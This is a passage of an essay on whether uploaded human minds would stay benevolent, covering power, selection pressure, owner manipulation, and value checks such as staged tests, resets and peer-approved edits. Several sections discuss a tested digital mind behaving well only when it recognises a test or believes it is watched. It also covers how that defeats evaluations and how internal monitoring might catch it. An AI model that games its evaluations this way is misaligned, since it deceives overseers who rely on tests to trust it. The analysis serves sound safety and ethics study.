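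The rival view is that power reveals what people were already like. In 2012 Katherine DeCelles and colleagues measured how important it was to students to be moral people, then had some of them write about having power and others about an ordinary day. Each student could take up to ten points from a shared pool, and more points meant a better chance of winning $100. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about power, students who cared little about being moral took about 7.5, while those who cared a lot took about 5.5. Power seemed to make the second group less selfish. But this experiment used much the same writing task as the one that failed to replicate, so it needs a large repeat before anyone relies on it.

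Both views could be partly right. If power mainly reveals character, the nurse would be a good candidate and the nurse's brother a bad one, since he is kind only because he needs company. If power also gradually makes people less honest, as Bendahan's second experiment suggests, even the nurse might be safe only for a while.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether power changed people's character or just their opportunities. In 2014, Raymond Fisman and colleagues compared Indian politicians who had won elections with the runners-up, and found that the winners' wealth grew about 3–5% a year faster. Winning may not have made anyone greedier, since runners-up who were just as greedy would have had fewer chances to take bribes.

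None of these people had anything like an emulation's power. The students controlled small sums for an hour or so, and knew that researchers would see what they chose. The politicians could lose the next election. An emulation might have power for subjective centuries over people who could neither remove it nor understand what it was doing. If small amounts of power do corrupt, this is alarming, but it would be rash to extrapolate from a few points in a game to so much power. Some people with nearly absolute power behaved terribly, but most of them had fought for it, so they may already have been unusually ruthless. People who never wanted power have rarely been chosen to hold it, but a committee could choose such a person for emulation.

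### How a population can change when nobody in it does

Even if no emulation changed its values, the population could become less kind if unkind people made more copies of themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) accepts that uploads could prevent copying errors by checking each copy against its original before running it. But he thinks this would be useless if a few of the first uploads were willing to copy themselves as fast as possible and give up everything except work. Anyone who kept some time for friends, music or jokes would earn less and could afford fewer copies.

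Suppose that 1% of emulations are ruthless, the rest are like the nurse, and the ruthless ones increase 5% faster in every round of copying. For each kind emulation there are at first 1/99 ruthless ones, and this ratio grows by a factor of 1.05 per round:

ratio after n rounds = 1.05ⁿ ÷ 99

The two groups are equal when 1.05ⁿ = 99, which takes about 94 rounds (ln 99 ÷ ln 1.05).

| Rounds of copying | Share that is ruthless |
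|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 94 | 50% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double within days. If each round took a week, the ruthless would be half the population in less than two years. Screening the first candidates so that one in a million were ruthless, instead of one in a hundred, would only delay this to 283 rounds, or about five and a half years. The kind emulations would still be kind, and there might even be more of them than before, but others would own most of the world's resources.

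The result depends on which group has the advantage. If customers preferred to hire emulations they could trust, kind emulations might increase 5% faster than ruthless ones, and the ruthless share would fall from 1% to almost nothing. Evidence from living workers is mildly discouraging. In 2012 Timothy Judge and colleagues reported that disagreeable American men earned about 18% more than agreeable ones, while for women the difference was about 5%. But being disagreeable is very different from being ruthless, and some of the pay difference may come from harder bargaining, which would not make anyone more productive.

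Bostrom argues that nobody has a strong reason to be confident that competition won't lead to a world of endless drudgery, though he does not claim that it will. He argues that a society could change which people prosper, for example by taxing the most single-minded workers, but that a country that did this alone would lose out to its rivals.

Selection could also favour devotion to a group. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a firm that trains thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, tests them all, uses the best as the template for the next generation and deletes the rest. This would work much better with copies who did not mind being deleted for the good of the group. Shulman calls groups of such copies superorganisms and thinks they could easily come to dominate an unregulated market.

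Members of a superorganism would be very unselfish towards each other, but the group could be dangerous to outsiders. Shulman describes two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own inhabitants. Ordinary people would see those losses as a catastrophe, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies and might think the war worthwhile. Being ready to die for a group does not make someone benevolent, and firms that bred emulations for loyalty might easily confuse the two. Shulman hopes that people will choose and test the first emulations carefully enough for benevolent ones to shape what follows.

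### Hanson's more hopeful view

In his Overcoming Bias blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that superorganisms would take over. He points out that teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty but nations achieve much less, so sharing values is probably difficult on a large scale. Copies that learned different jobs would also diverge and would be hard to merge again.

He thinks that property, contracts and trade could provide most of the benefits Shulman describes. For example, a person could agree before being copied that the copy would start with a certain amount of money and stop running when it could no longer pay. This would require people to keep agreements, but not to live only for their group. The copies would still need legal protection from theft and from enslavement by other emulations.

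Hanson also expects emulations to remain recognisably human, because he assumes that brains will stay too poorly understood for anyone to reorganise them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks. In Horgan's interview with him, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he says that emulations inherit their desires from "the spaghetti code that evolution gave humans", so they would mostly want the same range of things as people. If he is right, competition could only select among human characters, and some of Bostrom's strangest outcomes, such as a rich economy with nobody conscious in it, would be much less likely.

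This is reassuring about human nature in general, but less so about benevolence. Hanson told Horgan that most ems would be copies of the few hundred people who were most productive in their world. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of his book, puts the number of originals at 1,000 and describes competing clans with billions of members each, most of them living near subsistence. Most people in history also lived near subsistence, and many were kind, so poverty alone would not make such a society cruel. But if one of the few hundred originals was callous, there could be billions of callous copies. Hanson gives his forecast less than one chance in a thousand of being completely accurate, according to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

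### Whoever owns the computer

An emulation may not be free to choose whether to copy itself, though most people who write about such choices assume it is. It runs on hardware that somebody owns, and the owner may decide how many copies run, how fast, and for how long. An owner with access to the files could edit the nurse, but even one who had promised never to do so could still change her a great deal.

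Suppose that a company owns the nurse's hardware and wants her to put its interests ahead of her patients'. It runs a thousand copies of her for a week of subjective time, gives each one different experiences, and keeps the one that has become most compliant. It then makes a thousand copies of that one and starts again. If a week's experience typically strengthens or weakens a copy's commitment to her patients by 1%, the least committed of a thousand will have lost about 3.2%. After twenty rounds, the surviving copy will have only about 52% of the original commitment. Without selection, twenty such weeks would typically change it by less than 5% in either direction. At a thousand times human speed, all twenty rounds would take under three and a half hours.

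These numbers depend on the company measuring commitment accurately, which would be difficult, but they show how selection could turn small, random changes into a large one. The survivor would remember only twenty fairly ordinary weeks, and she could truthfully say that nobody had altered her. The company could even do this unintentionally. If it kept the most productive copy each week, it could end up selecting against the ones who stayed late with frightened patients.

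Owners could also influence her in more familiar ways, by deciding what news she received, whom she talked to and whether she could earn enough to keep running. Few employers have had so much control over a worker's life, and the isolation experiments suggest that controlling all of someone's information could make persuasion easier.

They might get her to behave badly without changing her values at all. In Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, in the early 1960s, 26 of 40 men followed instructions to give a protesting stranger what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts. Many were visibly distressed, which suggests that they still cared about the man they thought they were hurting. Unlike these men, who could have walked out of the laboratory, the nurse could not leave the computer unless its owner let her.

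## Ways to keep or check a transcribed person's values

A project could choose carefully whom to copy first. An owner who wanted the nurse to stay kind could then test the emulation, restart it from a stored state, or require other emulations to approve every edit. These measures guard against different threats, and much of the burden would fall on the nurse.

### Choosing the first person

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, propose a selection process that borrows from the way NASA picked its first astronauts. The project would advertise as widely as it could afford and consider volunteers aged 21 to 65. It would reject anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violence, or a diagnosis such as schizophrenia or antisocial personality disorder. It would also reject its own staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to volunteer. It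 would use questionnaires to find friendly, charitable people who dislike conflict and care little about power, and would make them a little tedious to put off less committed applicants. The finalists would then live with the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, because faking a personality is harder for months in person than on a questionnaire.

Most of this is sensible, but the preference for people who avoid conflict seems a mistake. Most of the men in Milgram's experiment kept giving shocks because they could not bring themselves to defy the experimenter. A gentle, passive person might do whatever the owner of the computer asked.

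The bigger difficulty is who would volunteer. The people who gave DNA to the Human Genome Project got nothing for it, so they probably acted from altruism. The first transcribed person would get what Feygin and colleagues call "a form of immortality", but Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Anders Sandberg likens a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. The prospect of immortality and the risk of death would together attract people who are dying, terrified of death or seeking power, along with a few who would risk their lives for others. Feygin and colleagues also want someone who has been happy for years, but happy people have the most to lose if the scan fails.

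Suppose that months of observation expose 80% of the applicants who want power and wrongly reject 20% of the others. If 2% of applicants want power, about 0.5% of those who pass will want it. If 20% of applicants do, the figure is about 6%. A committee might therefore do better to approach people whose past conduct is evidence of good values than to take applications. Some people, for example, gave a kidney to a stranger long before doing so could have helped them win immortality.

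Careful selection reduces the risk that the original was never benevolent, but it doesn't prevent copying errors or later change. Feygin and colleagues assume that the emulation will start as an exact replica, yet they think it quite likely that an immortal superintelligence would turn malicious at some point. If they are right, even a perfect choice of person would only delay that change.

### Comparing the copy with the original

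The project could use those months of observation to record how the original behaves, so that engineers could compare the emulation with that record after a destructive scan. Interviews would be of limited use because the nurse and her vain colleague would give the same answers. Private choices that involve a real sacrifice would be better, like those in the experiment that traded money against electric shocks.

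The comparison would need many choices. In the earlier model of helping, a copy whose warmth was 10% too weak helped 76% of the time instead of 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers would need about 1,700 choices from the original and as many from the copy. At ten a day, the original would need more than five months to make them. The result would apply only to the kinds of choice tested.

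### What a clean record proves

Engineers would worry most about rare but serious failures, such as stealing months from strangers who would never notice. They could stage such temptations and see whether the transcribed nurse ever gave in. Suppose she would steal in a fraction p of these situations. If the trials are independent, her chance of getting through n of them without a theft is

(1 − p)ⁿ

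By the usual standard of 95% confidence, a clean record rules out any value of p that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The number of trials must therefore be at least

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

After 59 perfect trials, engineers could say only that she probably fails less than about 5% of the time. Even a 1% failure rate would be alarming in someone with power. If she faced one such temptation every subjective day, with a 1% chance of giving in each time, she would have a 97% chance of giving in at least once in a subjective year.

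The calculation also makes the test look more reliable than it is, because independent trials would be hard to arrange. If engineers restarted the nurse from the same stored state and gave her the same temptation, a program with no randomness would do the same thing every time, so 59 runs would provide no more evidence than one. The engineers would need 59 different temptations, typical of those she would meet once she had power, and nobody knows what those would be.

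Engineers who kept adjusting her until she passed would learn even less. An emulation that steals 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials by luck. If the engineers made 20 useless adjustments and reran the trials after each, there would be a 63% chance that at least one version passed.

### When she knows it is a test

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, whose makers test her values before they release her. Bradley and Saad compare her to a prisoner, who has good reason to follow the rules whatever he thinks of the prison. If Emma knew that good behaviour would get her released, she might behave well until then and do as she liked afterwards.

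A clean record can be almost worthless as evidence if the transcribed person recognises most of the tests. Suppose the transcribed nurse recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. When she thinks a temptation is real, she steals 40% of the time. She then steals in only 4% of all tests, and has about a one in eleven chance of getting through 59 tests without a theft. If she recognised every test, no number of them would show what she would do unobserved.

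Emma's makers respond by deceiving her. They let her think she has escaped into the real world, give her what look like chances to copy herself or kill her enemies, and watch what she does. Bradley and Saad add that a company could keep an emulation unsure, after release, whether the testing had ended. That might make Emma safer, but she would then behave well partly because somebody might be watching, as the nurse's colleague does on the ward.

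The transcribed nurse would be hard to fool in a test, because she would remember agreeing to take part in the project even if her memory of each test were erased. If she behaved well in a test she had recognised, no one could tell from her conduct whether she did so because she is good or because she knew she was being tested.

Engineers might learn more from staged situations if they also observed the emulation's software directly, as Shulman suggests in a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias. If they could recognise the pattern of activity that accompanies the thought "this is a test", they could discard the trials in which it appeared. They would first have to learn what the pattern looks like in that particular emulation, and at the start they would have to rely on the emulation's own reports of when it was having the thought.

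### Trying an edit on a duplicate

Emulation would allow an experiment that can't be done in medicine. Before the nurse accepted an edit, engineers could start two duplicates of her from the same stored state, edit one, and give both the same work and companions for ten years. Any difference between them would be due to the edit or to chance, and repeating the test with more pairs would show which. Ten years might be long enough to reveal slow effects like those of the dopamine drugs, and at a thousand times human speed, it would take less than four days.

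Testing an edit on a duplicate first is probably the best available protection against a bad edit. Each new edit would need its own test, though, because it would act on a brain that earlier edits had already changed. Testing would not protect against a fault in the original scan, because both duplicates would have it.

Experimenting on duplicates would harm them. Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* quotes Shulman's prediction that experimental alterations would probably leave emulations "cognitively impaired or mentally ill".

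### Starting again from a stored copy

A reset restarts an emulation from an earlier stored state. In Shulman's superorganisms, each copy would work for a short time and then be replaced by a fresh copy of the same state, so that nobody ran long enough to change their loyalties. The members would agree in advance to be deleted. With the faulty learning rule described earlier, which took away 0.1% of the nurse's warmth every day, monthly resets would keep the loss below 3%, even if nobody measured her warmth or knew that it was falling.

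Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions run by digital minds could be extremely stable. Error correction can keep a stored file intact for as long as someone maintains the storage, so an institution could keep an exact record of its founders' values. They think only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could interrupt such an institution.

But that stability would also preserve the founders' mistakes. If a group of prosperous Europeans had stored themselves in 1700 and regularly reset copies of them had run an institution ever since, many of the people in charge today would see nothing wrong with slavery. The nurse would never come to care about animals. Each monthly reset would also restore any fault in the scan and any undiscovered weakness in the original, such as a temptation to steal from people who wouldn't notice.

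Resets also make people forget. The nurse could leave herself notes about the bed nets, but notes explaining why she had changed her mind about something might change it again, so her values could still drift. Forgetting would also make her easier to manipulate. If an operator had a 1% chance of talking her into something cruel on each attempt, and she forgot every attempt, the chance of succeeding within 299 attempts would be 95%.

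Whoever chose the nurse's stored state would have a lot of power over her. Shulman points out that an owner could save a worker's state regularly and find the most productive one. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma does her best paperwork when she believes she has just come back from a nice holiday, so her makers often restart her with that belief. An owner could do the same to the nurse and say it was to preserve her values.

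A gentler option would be to let the nurse run without resets and, every ten years, wake her younger self from the stored state to read the records and talk with her. If the older nurse had come to care about animals, she could explain how it happened, and her younger self might agree that the change was an improvement. This check would come close to applying the definition of value drift directly.

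The younger nurse might still reject a real improvement that she could understand only by living through it. Her older self, with decades more practice at arguing, might also persuade her to accept something bad. It would help if other people took part in the conversation.

### Approving each other's edits

Several transcribed people could each agree not to accept an edit without the others' approval. Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, partly in case one of them went wrong. At a workshop summarised in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019), Randal Koene, founder of the Carboncopies Foundation, raised the possibility that a single bad person might be uploaded and come to dominate everyone.

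How much the others' approval would help depends on the voting rule and on how different the reviewers are from one another. Suppose each reviewer misses one harmful edit in five and wrongly rejects one good edit in ten.

| Who decides | Harmful edits approved | Good edits approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 90% |
| Five independent reviewers, any of whom can veto | 0.03% | 59% |
| Five independent reviewers, by majority | 6% | 99% |
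| Five reviewers who always make the same mistakes | 20% | 90% |

With five independent reviewers, a veto stops almost every harmful edit but also blocks many good ones. That seems acceptable when a mistake could be permanent. Five copies of the nurse, however, would be much closer to the last row. An edit that made night shifts less upsetting would tempt all of them, and if one overlooked a danger, the others probably would too. Even five different people might share errors if the same machine had scanned them all.

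A good panel would therefore need people of different characters, preferably including some living ones. The living members would seem very slow to the nurse, but the delay might help by giving her time to change her mind about an edit she wanted after a bad week.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, suggest that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. They call this one of their weaker predictions. A larger first group would at least make it easier to find reviewers who differ from one another.

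Mutual approval covers only deliberate edits. The values of people who live and work together may also drift in the same direction, so each person would look normal to the others. Competition could also make a panel lenient. At the workshop, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, wondered what would happen if emulations could gain an advantage by sacrificing part of their humanity. A thief who stole the nurse's files could run a copy of her with no panel. Eckersley and Sandberg think the dangers of emulation depend heavily on whether computers can be kept secure.

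### Whether anyone may do this to a person

If the transcribed nurse counts morally, many of these measures could wrong her. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma's makers plausibly commit: creating her for their own purposes, destroying versions of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her labour, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any say in how society treats her. For example, the makers put her through betrayal and bereavement to check that her values are robust.

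Emma is a harder case than the nurse. She begins as an average of thousands of people's brains, and her makers spend millions of subjective years turning that average into a coherent mind with the values they want. The nurse would wake up with values of her own, so a project that only wanted to preserve those values would have much less reason to brainwash her. The original nurse could also agree to the tests before the scan, whereas Emma could not have agreed to anything before she was made.

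Bradley and Saad doubt that anyone can give informed consent to a process that depends on deceiving them. People in drug trials agree not to know whether they are getting a placebo, so the nurse could perhaps agree to some deception without knowing the details. But people in trials can also leave. If the transcribed nurse refused to go on after three days, engineers could restart her from the morning of the scan, when she was still willing. Feygin and colleagues also ask whether an emulation must honour a contract that only the original signed. A project could respond to both worries by treating any refusal as binding on every later restart.

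Sandberg has suggested a reason to think some resets do little harm. He told Live Science that death is bad partly because it ends experience and identity irreversibly, and that an emulation could instead have "partial deaths", losing only its memories since the last backup. On this view, ending a one-day test would be rather like giving a patient a sedative that stops them remembering an operation. Bradley and Saad, however, think that deleting copies of Emma probably destroys distinct people.

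The length of the test matters on either view. A duplicate who had lived for ten years would have friends, plans and perhaps a different opinion of the charity, and restoring the original state would not bring these back. Short tests are easier to justify but can't detect slow changes in values, and tests long enough to detect them would end with a duplicate who had a great deal to lose. The project could let such duplicates go on living, but would then have to support them indefinitely.

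Another problem with running the ten years in four days is that it would cut the duplicate off from living people. According to Gizmodo, one question is whether human emulations have a right to live at ordinary speed so they can take part in society. Sandberg also warns that early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations whom people would have a duty to look after. Researchers might not be allowed to switch these emulations off, and he is unsure whether they could store them while trying to make a better version.

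Bradley and Saad consider several replies that Emma's makers might give. One is that the makers could compensate for her suffering with a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad answer by citing the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who points out that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her in the nose. Pleasure for a later Emma would also do nothing for the ones already deleted. Keeping backups would avoid some deletions, but they think it would do so by creating more people who might eventually be deleted.

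Another reply is that Emma may not be conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50% chance that she is conscious and has interests of her own. They argue that even a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a person's would require a justification. For example, if 299 trials each ended with a deletion, and each deletion had a 1% chance of being as bad as a death, the expected harm would equal about three deaths. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones, and he thinks people should assume that emulated humans have feelings too. He suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers. The nurse could have them too, but they would spoil any test of whether she would accept pain to help someone.

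The makers' strongest reply is that releasing an untested emulation would be worse. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often excused atrocities against outsiders this way. They also object to the claim that a company must hurry to beat less scrupulous rivals, since companies that act on this claim create the race they fear.

The reply is more persuasive in the nurse's case. She could agree to a limited number of tests beforehand, and a benevolent person would probably want to know whether she had become dangerous. But the reply justifies only tests that reveal something. If she saw through 59 staged bereavements, they would hurt her without revealing anything, and if she found out about them later, she might trust and care about people less.

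Someone would have to enforce these limits. Carboncopies' *Ethics Framework* says people need to decide before the technology matures who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that competing institutions would protect emulations better than a monopoly. If the nurse could move to another host, she could escape an owner who tested her cruelly. But an emulation who had turned callous could use the same freedom to find a host that did no testing.
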